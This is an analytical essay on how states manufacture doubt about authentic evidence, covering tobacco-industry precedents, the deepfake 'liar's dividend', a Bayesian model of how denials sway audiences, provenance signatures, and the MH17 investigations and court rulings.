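# State campaigns to cast doubt on authentic evidence, and what generative AI changes

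## What manufactured doubt is and how it differs from honest dispute

Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort to make well-supported evidence seem uncertain, whether or not anyone believes the alternative explanation. The best-known example is the cigarette industry's campaign. Governments use the practice against authentic evidence of their own acts, meaning recordings, documents, samples or testimony that are what they are presented as. The best documented state campaigns concern the missile that brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war, and the killing of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha in 2022. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, has since made it easy to claim that any recording was made by a machine.

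Ordinary propaganda aims to make people believe a particular story. It fails if the audience rejects the story, so the propagandist has a reason to keep it consistent. A doubt campaign needs only to convince enough people that nobody can know what happened, because a public that believes this will not press for sanctions or a trial. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says Russian disinformation about Ukraine is meant to undermine the official version of events, and even the idea that a true version exists, and so to foster "a kind of policy paralysis". In practice the two aims overlap. A government may hope that some people will believe its rival story and be content if the rest are left unsure what happened.

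### From tobacco to the "firehose of falsehood"

In 1954 the six major American cigarette manufacturers created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which offered well-paid work to scientists willing to question the evidence that smoking kills, according to CSTS's *Blowing Smoke*, a history from a tobacco research centre at the University of Alabama. They did so on the advice of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway tell that story in their book *Merchants of Doubt*, and a passage in LitCharts' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee Quotes in Merchants of Doubt* lists what followed: opinion polls to guide the campaign, booklets for doctors and politicians, and pressure on journalists to treat a settled question as a debate. The industry's position was that there was "no proof". A 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, quoted in SourceWatch's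 *Smoking and Health Proposal*, reads "Doubt is our product" and explains that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. The companies only needed smokers to think the question was still open, not that cigarettes were safe.

Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared the tobacco campaign with four others, including the coal industry's on black lung disease and the sugar industry's on heart disease. They define manufactured doubt as the "deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts" to promote an agenda, often for money. The word "knowable" is important because it distinguishes a doubt campaign, which targets questions the available evidence has settled, from honest dispute over open questions. A government that manufactures doubt usually benefits by escaping blame.

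Paul and Matthews (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, named the state version of manufactured doubt in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*. They described a style that Russia had developed since its 2008 incursion into Georgia, with many channels, high volume, speed, constant repetition, no regard for truth and no commitment to consistency. In a talk covered in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), Christopher Paul suggested why sources that contradict themselves can still persuade. Sheer volume is persuasive, he said, and people find it hard to give up whatever they heard and accepted first. He compared the many explanations for MH17 to chaff, the foil strips that aircraft release to confuse radar, because propagandists put out many rumours and see which catch on. Meanwhile, people lose trust in all sources, including the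 few reliable ones. The paper's subtitle, "Why It Might Work and Options to Counter It", is suitably cautious, because Paul and Matthews drew on general psychology, which doesn't show how many people any given Russian campaign has influenced.

The word "model" also suggests a plan, and other analysts doubt that there is one. CREST found no playbook, only piecemeal, opportunist work by many partly coordinated actors, whose stories shifted with circumstances. In *Controlling Chaos*, a study for the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, Mark Galeotti likewise sees no grand strategy beyond weakening the EU and NATO and making Europe more congenial to Moscow, though he adds that Russia does try to coordinate certain operations. The two views are compatible, because people who improvise towards a common aim can produce much the same falsehoods as people who follow orders.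 CREST calls the falsehoods reactive but also suspects that the extra labour of rebutting so many versions "may well be a deliberate feature". A campaign can be deliberate without a master plan if officials knowingly set out to cast doubt on a particular piece of evidence.

### The recurring moves

Companies and states use the same replies to evidence against them. The replies below are listed roughly in order of how much they concede, starting with the least, though an accused party may use several at once.

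1. Deny the event. Soldiers without insignia took over Crimea in early 2014, and by CREST's account President Vladimir Putin denied for a year that Russian troops were there.
2. Call it staged. Once pictures circulate, the denial shifts to the pictures: the other side arranged the scene or hired actors. Russian officials said this about Bucha.
3. Blame the victim's side, or failing that a third party. For nearly half a century the Soviet government blamed Germany for the massacre of Polish officers at Katyn, which its own secret police had carried out.
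4. Attack the source. Syngenta, which makes the weedkiller atrazine, went after a scientist personally when he found that the chemical disrupted the hormones of aquatic animals. For a government the target may be a witness or an investigator.
5. Demand impossible proof. No study can watch one cigarette cause one tumour, so a company that insists on that kind of proof can insist for ever.
6. Obstruct the investigators. After the loss of MH17, CREST notes, the Russian government and its separatist allies hindered access to the crash site. Obstruction also feeds the demand for proof, because the accused can then complain about gaps that they themselves created.

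Several of these versions contradict one another. If nothing happened, nothing was staged, and if the dead are actors, neither side killed them. Someone trying to persuade people would have to choose between the versions, but someone trying to spread doubt can leave them all in circulation.

### The liar's dividend

To call a recording staged, an official once had to give at least some account of who had staged it and how. Now that AI can be used to make deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos made or altered to show something that did not happen, he can dismiss a recording without that explanation. This idea comes from *Deep Fakes*, by the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018), published in its final form in the *California Law Review* in 2019.

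Most of the harms listed in *Deep Fakes* come from people believing a fake, but the list ends with harm from people disbelieving something real. A liar might forge a recording that contradicts an accusation, though an expert may expose it. Or he might denounce the genuine recording as a deepfake, which sounds more plausible the more the public has heard about deepfakes. *Deep Fakes* calls this benefit the "liar's dividend" and points out that it grows in proportion to the success of efforts to educate the public about fakes, so the obvious remedy for forgery makes false denial easier.

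In 2018, Chesney and Citron predicted the liar's dividend from existing distrust of the news and people's known readiness to accept a convenient excuse, but they had no measurements of the effect. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) later reported experiments that found a dividend for American politicians, mostly when people learned of the scandal through text rather than video. The dividend is also separate from a campaign to create doubt, since a spokesman can gain it with one sentence, and a guilty party can benefit from public suspicion it did nothing to create.

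### Doubt in good faith

Many people doubt a true accusation without having been deceived or wanting to help the accused. Governments have made false accusations about atrocities and weapons before, and anyone who remembers them has good reason to hesitate.

On 10 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a fifteen-year-old girl who gave only the name Nayirah told a caucus of the US Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them on a hospital floor to die. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story in the months before the war, and several senators cited it when they backed the use of force. After the liberation, investigators from Middle East Watch, a human rights group, went to the hospitals and cemeteries. The group's *Kuwait's "Stolen" Incubators* (1992) contradicts most of the story. The incubators at the main maternity hospital were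 all still there, and staff who had worked through the occupation said nothing of the kind had happened on their wards. The rumour might have started with a burial register entry for thirty infants on a single day in August, but nineteen of them had died before the invasion. Other witnesses had put the dead at 72, 92, 120 and 312, in a country with about 200 incubators, most of them probably empty. Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington. Hill and Knowlton, the firm that had advised the cigarette makers in the 1950s, organised the Kuwaiti side of the hearing.

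Iraqi forces really had killed hundreds of people in Kuwait, and Middle East Watch complained that the false story had diverted attention from those crimes. Its investigators also recalled that Britain and France had claimed during the First World War that German soldiers bayoneted Belgian babies, and had later admitted that this was false. The memory of that false claim contributed to scepticism a generation later, when reports of the Nazi death camps began to arrive.

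The 2003 Iraq war gave a much larger audience the same reason for caution. American intelligence agencies had told the government in October 2002 that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical ones and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. "These assessments were all wrong," a presidential commission concluded in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report. Almost everything the agencies believed about Iraq's supposed mobile germ factories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Material from another informant, whom officials had discredited almost a year earlier, still appeared in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council. The commission blamed poor collection and poor analysis and found no evidence that political pressure had shaped the assessments. That finding does not settle how candidly politicians used the agencies'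 work.

When a government confidently makes a false claim, it hardly matters to the audience whether it lied or made a mistake. Someone who doubted American claims about Syrian chemical weapons in 2013, ten years after the United States was wrong about Iraq's weapons, was drawing on relevant experience. So "manufactured" describes the conduct of whoever produces the doubt, not people who are merely unconvinced.

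### Telling a campaign from a dispute

Goldberg and Vandenberg looked for signs of manufactured doubt. They catalogued 28 tactics and found five in every case they studied: attacking the design of unwelcome studies, recruiting reputable allies, misrepresenting data, using hyperbolic language, and gaining influence over government. They take these five as the strongest sign that doubt is manufactured. That inference is shaky because every organisation in their sample was a well-documented offender, and they included no honest controversies for comparison. Scientists with no stake in the outcome also attack study designs all the time. A behaviour can distinguish manufactured from honest doubt only if honest doubters seldom show it. Four signs meet that standard better, though not equally well.

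Claims that contradict each other are one sign of manufactured doubt. Honest investigators also consider several hypotheses at once, and a disorganised government will contradict itself by accident, as Russia's may if its practice is as piecemeal as CREST believes. But honest investigators drop the hypotheses that fail. CREST found that the Russian authorities and media made little or no effort to drop a story, even after convincing evidence that it was false.

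Fabricated evidence is a strong sign of manufactured doubt, since honest doubters have no need to forge anything. But an honest party can still pass on someone else's forgery. American agencies, for example, failed to check the authenticity of papers about a supposed Iraqi deal for uranium from Niger, which turned out to be forged. It therefore matters who made the forgery and whether the government keeps using it after experts expose it.

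On its own, refusing access is the weakest sign of manufactured doubt, because a government may be hiding something other than the crime it is accused of. Iraq kept every independent body out of occupied Kuwait, and its deputy prime minister threatened "to cut off the leg of any person" who came to investigate without permission, but the story that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies from incubators there was false. Iraq also obstructed UN weapons inspectors for years, yet by 2003 it had no substantial stockpiles of banned weapons.

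The best way to tell manufactured doubt from honest dispute is to see whether people repeat a claim after it has been refuted. Amnesty International had credited the incubator claim in December 1990, but after its investigators visited Kuwait, it announced in April 1991 that "the story did not stand up". Kuwait's officials kept defending the claim. When journalists saw incubators in the hospitals during the occupation, the officials said that Iraq had brought them back for show. When investigators saw them after liberation, the ambassador later said that Kuwait had bought replacements. The US embassy in Kuwait backed the story as late as February 1992, in a cable conceding that its officers had not pursued the accounts systematically. Kuwait wanted the world to believe one story, so this was ordinary propaganda rather than a doubt campaign. Repeating a refuted claim shows indifference to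 the truth, which is common to both, but a doubt campaign is distinguished by its spread of incompatible explanations.

Accusers can fail these tests too, and a denial from a brutal government may be true. By 2002 American analysts had come to require evidence that Iraq did not have weapons, a demand no country could easily meet. When Iraq said its aluminium tubes were for rockets, the analysts called this a cover story, but postwar investigators concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

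None of these signs shows intent directly. Tobacco companies put their intent in writing, but governments seldom release comparable documents, so the case against a state usually rests on several signs together.

Different kinds of evidence on state campaigns are useful for different questions. Courts and official investigators establish what happened and, separately, who did it, each to a stated standard of proof (how sure a body must be before it makes a finding), but they rarely examine who believed the denials. Experiments measure belief, but usually over a few minutes and among people with no stake in the event. News reports of officials dismissing real footage as AI show that the tactic is in use, but they miss the cases nobody caught. Measurements of AI-assisted propaganda help establish its cost and persuasiveness, and technical trials test whether a photographer can prove a picture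 genuine. Old cases with open archives show how long a false denial can last. None of this evidence settles the more basic question of how far an explanation that hardly anyone finds convincing should move a person who weighs evidence correctly.

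## How doubt works on a reasoning audience: a probability model

A false denial can make a careful person less sure of a true accusation even if she thinks the denial is probably a lie. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows why. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

### What a video is worth

Suppose someone hears that a government has attacked a town and gives the claim even odds. Then a video of the attack appears. How much it should change her belief depends on the probability that such a video would appear if the attack happened, say 0.9, and the probability f that a successful fake would appear if it didn't.

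Suppose that in a thousand cases like hers, the attack happened in 500, and 450 of those yield a video. If f is 0.01, the other 500 cases yield five fakes, so 450 of the 455 videos are genuine and she should put the probability of an attack at about 0.99. If f is 0.3, they yield 150 fakes, so 450 of the 600 videos are genuine and the probability falls to 0.75. It falls, even though the footage is the same, because she thinks someone could have faked it more easily.

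A shortcut is to use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.9 divided by f, or 90 when fakes are rare and 3 when they are common. She multiplies her starting odds by that ratio and gets 90 to 1 or 3 to 1. The ratios of independent sources multiply, so three videos from three unconnected people, each with f at 0.3, give odds of 27 to 1, or a belief of 0.96. She can therefore be nearly sure even when fakes are common, provided the sources are independent.

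The philosopher Don Fallis applied this kind of reasoning to AI fakes in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), arguing that they reduce the amount of information videos carry. As Harris explains in *Real Fakes* (2022), Fallis compares them to harmless king snakes that have the colouring of the venomous coral snake. The more of these king snakes there are, the less a predator can learn from the pattern. Harris adds that the fakes need not exist yet to weaken the evidence. If a currency were very easy to counterfeit, the look of a banknote would be weak evidence that it was real, even if few forgeries were in circulation. But the mere possibility of a fake can't be enough to destroy knowledge, since people have always been able to lie and we still learn from what they tell us. For Harris, it matters how probable convincing fakes of the relevant kind are.

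So f depends on what the footage shows. Harris notes that most deepfakes are pornographic, and their number has little bearing on whether someone forged a missile strike. A video of a politician using a slur is more likely to be forged than one of him uttering a platitude, because nobody gains much from forging the platitude. People have strong motives to forge atrocity footage in wartime, so f may be higher there than for most news. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, a reply to Fallis, grants that deepfakes produce more false positives but argues that the threat may be negligible. That is possible under this model, since tripling f from 0.01 to 0.03 only lowers her belief from 0.99 to 0.97. Much of the disagreement is about how large f is for a given kind of footage.

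### Where a campaign can push

A bare denial should hardly move her. Guilty and innocent governments both deny attacks, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to one. A denial has more effect if she trusts the government. Suppose she thinks it would deny a real attack only 30 per cent of the time and a false accusation 95 per cent of the time. Its denial then lowers her probability that the accusation is true from 0.75 to 0.49, but from 0.99 only to 0.97. To sway people who don't trust it, a government has to change something else in the calculation.

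The campaign can make its audience believe fakes are more common without forging anything, or even lying. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated the tobacco companies' strategy. In their model, scientists test two options, one slightly better than the other, and share the results. Policy makers start out sceptical of the better option, listen to some of the scientists and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A propagandist also sends them real results, but only those that happen by chance to favour the worse option. Under many settings the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite, although policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to deceive. The policy makers' mistake is to treat the propagandist's selection as a fair sample, which a warier reasoner would not do.

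A state can treat fakes the same way. Any long war produces some forged or mislabelled clips. An official who publicises every one of them and never mentions the genuine footage will raise the audience's estimate of f, even if everything he says is true. Weatherall and colleagues also found that journalists who try to be fair by reporting both sides can unintentionally have the same effect as a propagandist.

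**A campaign can make separate sources look like one conspiracy.** With f again at 0.3, suppose that two of the videos could have come from a single forger, who would have released both. A real attack yields both videos with probability 0.81 (0.9 times 0.9), and the forger yields both with probability 0.3. The ratio is 2.7, so her belief is 0.73, slightly lower than after one video. A third source that the forger could not have controlled raises it to 0.89.

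The conspiracy claim can do damage even if she doesn't accept it. If she gives it a one-in-five chance of being true, three videos leave her probability at 0.90 instead of 0.96. A fourth and a fifth raise it only to about 0.91, because nearly all her remaining doubt is about the conspiracy, and a conspiracy could produce five videos as easily as three. This gives a government a reason to accuse the rescuers, the witnesses and the investigators of working together.

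**Adding rival explanations** can work even when everyone agrees that the video is real. With f back at 0.01, she is almost certain there was an attack, but then it occurs to her that the rebels might have done it. She had split her starting belief equally between a government attack and no attack, and now moves 0.1 of it from "no attack" to "the rebels". A rebel attack would produce the same video, so the video can't help her tell who did it. She is still 0.99 sure that there was an attack, but only 0.83 sure that the government was behind it. If she moves another 0.1 from "no attack" to an accident that would look the same on film, her belief that the government was behind it drops to 0.71. The rebels and an accident can't both be to blame, but the two explanations still add up because each takes its own share of her belief.

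She should give a rival story weight only if it has some merit, and if she knew who was supplying the stories, she could count them as evidence against the supplier. If a guilty government is five times as likely as an innocent one to put out a string of incompatible explanations, noticing the string raises her probability of guilt from 0.71 to 0.92. She can notice it only if she sees that the stories have a common origin, and one advantage of spreading them through many channels may be that it hides this.

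### Enough doubt to prevent action

Parliaments, courts and allies each need a certain level of belief before they will act. Suppose a parliament thinks that punishing an innocent government would be nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go. It should then act only if it is more than 0.9 sure. A denial that lowers its belief from 0.99 to 0.75 therefore prevents action, even though the parliament still thinks the accused is three times as likely to be guilty as innocent. Criminal courts deliberately require a high level of belief, but they rarely state it as a number.

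A government may fail to act on evidence even when it knows the evidence is sound. *Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018) models a benevolent but populist government that maximises welfare as its citizens perceive it, so an industry can change policy by changing what citizens perceive.

The House of Commons faced such a decision on 29 August 2013, eight days after a chemical attack near Damascus. The Joint Intelligence Committee's *Syria* (2013), a letter to the prime minister, David Cameron, from the chairman of Britain's top intelligence assessment body, described the footage as "very difficult to falsify", which amounts to a low f. The committee had tested claims that the attack was faked or carried out by rebels, and it found no plausible alternative to the Syrian government's responsibility. It still judged that responsibility "highly likely" rather than certain, and was less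 confident about the motive.

According to Hansard's *House of Commons* (2013), the official record of the debate, Cameron cited at least 95 videos but conceded that there was "no 100% certainty about who is responsible". The videos were strong evidence that an attack had happened, but to identify the culprit he had to rely on which side had chemical weapons, its record of using them and some intelligence.

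The opposition Labour Party proposed an amendment calling for compelling evidence that the Syrian government was responsible, according to the BBC's *Labour's Syria amendment in full*. When another MP asked the Labour leader, Ed Miliband, whether the committee's evidence was compelling, he called it "important evidence" and said more was needed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013). Cameron's motion already required a report from UN inspectors and a second vote before any British strike, though it noted that the inspectors' mandate did not include assigning blame. MPs rejected the amendment by 332 votes to 220 and the motion by 285 to 272, according to the UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013).

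The votes don't show that Syrian or Russian denials decided the outcome. Cameron attributed the public's scepticism to the 2003 Iraq war, and MPs also questioned whether strikes would be legal or would work. But Britain did not strike the Syrian government, even though British intelligence thought it highly likely to be guilty. Delay can also help the accused. The Joint Intelligence Committee warned that the longer inspectors waited for access, the harder it would be to establish the chain of evidence beyond reasonable doubt.

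### What happens when most genuine recordings carry a signature

One response to fakes is provenance, a record of where a file came from and how it has changed, which a camera can attach as a digital signature. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write the liar's dividend as a Bayesian sum that includes signatures. They ask how likely a political recording is to be genuine if it has no signature and has passed a fake detector:

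(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − e) ÷ [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − e) + π(1 − s)]

Here π is the share of recordings in circulation that are synthetic, c the share of genuine ones that carry a signature, s the share of fakes the detector catches, and e the share of genuine recordings it flags by mistake. The liar's dividend is one minus this probability.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 recordings are synthetic, and a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings. If no recordings are signed, 665 genuine ones and 30 fakes pass the detector, so a recording that passes is 96 per cent likely to be real. If the detector catches only 70 per cent of fakes, that falls to 88 per cent. If 90 per cent of the genuine recordings are signed, only about 67 unsigned genuine recordings pass the better detector, along with the same 30 fakes. An unsigned recording that passes is then 69 per cent likely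 to be real, or 42 per cent with the weaker detector.

Darapaneni and colleagues regard this as how provenance should work, since it penalizes not signing. That suits a political campaign, which can sign what it wants people to believe. But a witness in a besieged town may have an old phone that can't sign recordings, or use a messaging app that strips the signature, and is then penalized despite having done nothing wrong. A careful viewer would ask how many genuine recordings from that town carry signatures. If hardly any do, a missing signature should not count against the witness. An official who wants to discredit the footage can quote the worldwide signing rate instead.

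Real people may penalise a missing mark even when its absence carries no information. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, asked 1,568 Americans which news headlines they would share. For one group they stamped three quarters of the false headlines "FALSE" and three quarters of the true ones "TRUE", so a missing stamp was no clue to whether a headline was true. The researchers' Bayesian model therefore predicted no effect on unstamped headlines, but the odds that people would share one were about a fifth lower than in a group that saw no stamps. These were hypothetical choices about headlines, not judgments of war footage. A closer test is *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), an experiment with 595 people in the United States and Britain, in which incomplete or invalid provenance information led some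 participants to disbelieve honest media.

### Where the model breaks down

The viewer in these examples has no stake in the answer. A viewer who supports the accused can assign a high f to footage that embarrasses her side and a low f to footage that embarrasses the enemy, and her calculations will still be consistent. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the war in Sudan, argues that users' own biases, as well as false information, make them indifferent to the truth, and that suspected deepfakes add to a general scepticism that leads people to reject genuine material. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* notes that greater uncertainty can strengthen motivated reasoning, the habit of reaching the conclusion one wanted.

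How much this matters is in dispute. In experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, warnings reduced belief in false headlines more when the headlines suited the reader's politics, which is the reverse of what motivated reasoning predicts. But a warning on a made-up headline tests motivated reasoning less severely than evidence that one's own army has killed civilians. A denial can also rally supporters. *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, a brief from the governance research network EGAP, describes how an accusation of fakery gives supporters an enemy to blame, an effect that does not depend on their estimate of f.

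Inattention is a more basic problem, because many people never do the calculation. Darapaneni and colleagues accept that voters mostly do not update their beliefs, and suggest that the harm may come from giving people an excuse to disbelieve what is genuine. Harris points out that a person who knows she could tell real from fake may still decide it is too much work. People also use shortcuts. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, participants judged posts by whether they had a label, even when the labelling was wrong.

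### Predictions

If the model is roughly right, several things should show up in the evidence on real campaigns and in experiments.

1. Denial should do most damage to evidence that people think is easy to fake. Written reports should suffer more than video, and the gap should narrow as convincing AI video becomes familiar.
2. General warnings about fakes should reduce belief in genuine footage even among people who have no side in the dispute. If only partisans react, motivated reasoning is the better explanation.
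3. Confirmation from an unconnected source should restore most of the lost belief, and extra clips from the same channel should restore very little.
4. Campaigns should put effort into tying witnesses and investigators together, and should turn to the question of who was responsible once the event itself is hard to deny. They should also be busiest before votes and rulings.
5. As signing spreads, people should trust genuine unsigned recordings less, including recordings from places where few phones can sign.

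## The MH17 record: claims, investigations and court findings

Flight MH17 is a good first test of the predictions above because Russia has been answering the same accusation about it since July 2014, and investigators and judges have checked most of its answers.

On 17 July 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, a Boeing 777 flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. The most detailed official account of the case is the 2025 judgment in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* by the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European governments.

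The weapon was a Buk, an anti-aircraft system that normally works as a group of eleven vehicles, including a command post and a separate search radar. The launcher in the separatists' territory was operating alone, and its own radar could positively identify only its own side's military aircraft. It classed everything else, including airliners, as a "foe". Ukraine had closed the airspace up to about ten kilometres because the separatists had portable missiles that could reach an altitude of six kilometres, but a Buk can reach twenty-four. The judges accepted a Dutch court's finding that whoever fired most likely took the airliner for a military plane, so the case against Russia doesn't depend on a motive for killing the passengers.

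### The Russian accounts

On 21 July, four days after the crash, the Russian Ministry of Defence held a press conference at which it suggested two ways Ukraine could have shot down the airliner. The ministry said it had detected a Ukrainian Su-25, a ground-attack jet, close to the airliner. It also presented satellite images of Ukrainian Buk launchers, which it said were in the area on the day of the attack. That same day, Russia voted with the rest of the UN Security Council for a resolution asking all states to assist the investigation.

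Dutch prosecutors asked for the raw radar data and the original satellite images in October 2014. Russia did not supply readable radar data until August 2017, and then supplied only part of it. It never supplied the original images. Investigators analysed the low-resolution copies it sent and found that the satellites had not taken the pictures on the dates the ministry gave. The European Court of Human Rights called the claim about the jet and the radar data "demonstrably untrue".

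The wreckage was also evidence against a jet. The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported in September 2014 that a large number of high-energy objects had pierced the aircraft from outside. Its final report, in October 2015, concluded that the weapon was a Buk missile. Investigators had found metal fragments in the cockpit and in the bodies of the crew, some shaped like a bow tie, and one type of Buk warhead contains pieces of that shape.

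**The manufacturer's presentations.** Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, was under European sanctions, which gave it its own reason to contest the findings. At a press conference in June 2015 it agreed that a Buk had destroyed the plane, but its engineers argued from the damage pattern that the missile had come from near the village of Zaroshchenske, west of the site that other investigators favoured. Zaroshchenske was one of the places where the ministry, citing satellite images, had put a Ukrainian Buk. In October 2015, on the day the Safety Board published its final report, the company presented a new experiment in which it had detonated a warhead beside the nose of an old airliner. It still argued for the same launch site but now identified the missile as an older model, which it said the Russian army no longer used.

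This is the most serious of the Russian accounts, because engineers can dispute a damage pattern in good faith and Almaz-Antey knew the weapon better than anyone. Russia's representative complained to the Strasbourg court that the Dutch authorities had classified an Almaz-Antey report and that it came out only in 2021, at the trial in The Hague. If so, the trial judges could still consider it, and they rejected the alternative launch site.

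**The radar data of 2016.** In September 2016 Russia's defence ministry presented radar data that it said it had newly recovered. It argued that the Joint Investigation Team (JIT) had the wrong launch site, because the data showed no missile approaching from the east. Two days later the JIT announced that the missile had come from a separatist-held field south of the town of Snizhne. Radar can miss a small, fast object, so the data is weak evidence that there was no missile. The data also showed no other jet, which is much stronger evidence that none was there, because a jet is far larger and slower than a missile.

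In May 2018 the JIT announced that the launcher belonged to the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. At a press conference that September, Russia's defence ministry produced documents tracing serial numbers on recovered missile parts to a unit in Ukraine, and said the missile had been in Ukrainian hands since 1987. It also said that videos of the launcher on the road were doctored, citing supposed errors of perspective as proof.

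Ukraine was a Soviet republic in 1987. Even if the delivery records are genuine, they show where the Soviet army sent a missile. They do not show who had it twenty-seven years later or where the launcher stood. The JIT had also authenticated video images of the launcher recorded inside Russia on 23 and 24 June 2014. When it asked Russian authorities where that launcher had come from and who its crew were, they answered that the images had been manipulated and that there were therefore no grounds for replying. The European Court of Human Rights held that this could not excuse them, since the evidence of a Russian launcher was already overwhelming when the request arrived.

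The ministry's 2018 reply was an early attempt to exploit the liar's dividend, before most people had heard of deepfakes. It still had to explain how a forger might have faked the evidence, and anyone could then check that explanation.

### Where the accounts collide

In one press conference, the ministry put forward two incompatible explanations, that a jet had brought down the plane and that a ground-launched missile had. The radar claim of 2014 contradicts the radar data of 2016. Almaz-Antey named one model of missile in June 2015 and another in October. In 2018 the ministry relied on serial numbers from missile parts that the JIT had collected and displayed, while claiming that videos the JIT had authenticated were forged.

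Some of this is compatible with honest inquiry. A ministry might list every possibility four days after a crash, and a company that runs a new test ought to revise its conclusion. But in 2016 the ministry did not say that it was withdrawing the jet claim or explain what its radar operators had seen. Had it done both, its move from the jet to the missile could have passed for progress.

The wrong dates on the satellite images are harder to excuse, because a ministry knows when its own satellites took a picture. The ministry that held the press conferences also owned the launcher. The Dutch criminal court observed that Russian evidence against Ukraine had several times turned out "to have been falsified or there were evident traces of manipulation". The European Court of Human Rights went further and found it proved beyond doubt that the ministry's disclosures were aimed at undermining the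 investigation and "deliberately setting false trails".

Every version blamed Ukraine, though the story changed, so this was partly ordinary propaganda. A Russian viewer could believe the conclusion without following the details, while a foreign viewer who tried to follow them would find a jet, two possible missiles and a dispute about shadows in a video.

The timing fits the prediction that a campaign will be busiest around rulings. The manufacturer spoke on the day of the Safety Board's report, and the ministry spoke two days before the JIT's first findings. This is weak support, since an innocent party would also want to respond the same day.

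### What the investigators and courts found

Five bodies have examined the case, and each answered a somewhat different question.

The Dutch Safety Board investigated the cause of the crash without assigning guilt. According to the Strasbourg court's summary, the Board concluded that a Buk missile fired from separatist-held territory had destroyed the plane, and it left the exact launch point to forensic work. The Board also criticised Ukraine for not closing the airspace completely when, in its view, there was enough reason to do so. That was a real failing, but it concerns why the airliner was there, not who fired the missile.

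The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium and Ukraine set up the JIT, a criminal investigation, in August 2014, and Malaysia also took part. The JIT named the launch field in 2016, the brigade in 2018 and four suspects in 2019. It suspended its work in February 2023. By then it had learned more about the crew and how the decision to supply the launcher was made, but not enough to prosecute. It said any new evidence would have to come from Russia.

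A Dutch criminal court in The Hague tried the four men, three Russians and a Ukrainian, from March 2020. On 17 November 2022 it convicted three of them of causing the crash and of murder, and sentenced them to life imprisonment in their absence. It acquitted the fourth, Oleg Pulatov, the only defendant represented by lawyers. The court also found that Russia had exercised overall control of the separatists' self-declared Donetsk republic since mid-May 2014. Neither the prosecutors nor the defendants appealed.

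The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, voted on 12 May 2025 that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under international air law. Australia and the Netherlands had brought the case under Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". According to ICAO (2025), the council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between member states. Its members are governments, not judges, so its vote carries less weight as a finding of fact than a trial verdict does. Russia had walked out of the proceedings in June 2024, saying it did not recognise the council's authority over the case.

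On 9 July 2025, the Strasbourg court unanimously held Russia responsible for the MH17 deaths. At an earlier stage, it had found beyond reasonable doubt that Russia supplied the launcher in response to the separatists' requests for anti-aircraft weapons. The judges reasoned that either a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired the missile and that Russia was legally responsible in either case, so they did not decide which.

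The judgment is unusual because it treated Russia's denials as part of the offence. A state that may have killed people has a duty under the Convention to investigate and to cooperate with others who do. The judges held that Russia's own inquiries were piecemeal and meant to deflect blame, and that they had regularly produced claims "at best inaccurate and at worst a complete fabrication". The shorter phrase associated with the ruling, "inaccurate and fabricated information", comes from the court's own summaries, including the European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A* (2025). According to the court's press release, *The Court holds Russia accountable for widespread and flagrant abuses* (2025), Russia's continued denial and failure to investigate had prolonged the families' wait for answers. The court found that their suffering, to which the eight months taken to finish recovering the bodies also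 contributed, amounted to inhuman treatment.

### How independent the findings are

The five findings against Russia overlap, so they corroborate each other less than five independent findings would. The Strasbourg judges based their account on the JIT's material and noted that it agreed with the verdict in The Hague, but that verdict also rested largely on the JIT's investigation. Anyone who distrusts the JIT therefore has reason to give less weight to the rulings that relied on it.

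The investigation team's membership gives some grounds for suspicion, at least on paper. Ukraine was a member even though Russia was accusing it of the crime, and the four other members had lost citizens. Russia asked to join in June 2015 and was refused. Governments don't usually let a suspect join an investigation, but that rule makes Ukraine's membership awkward too.

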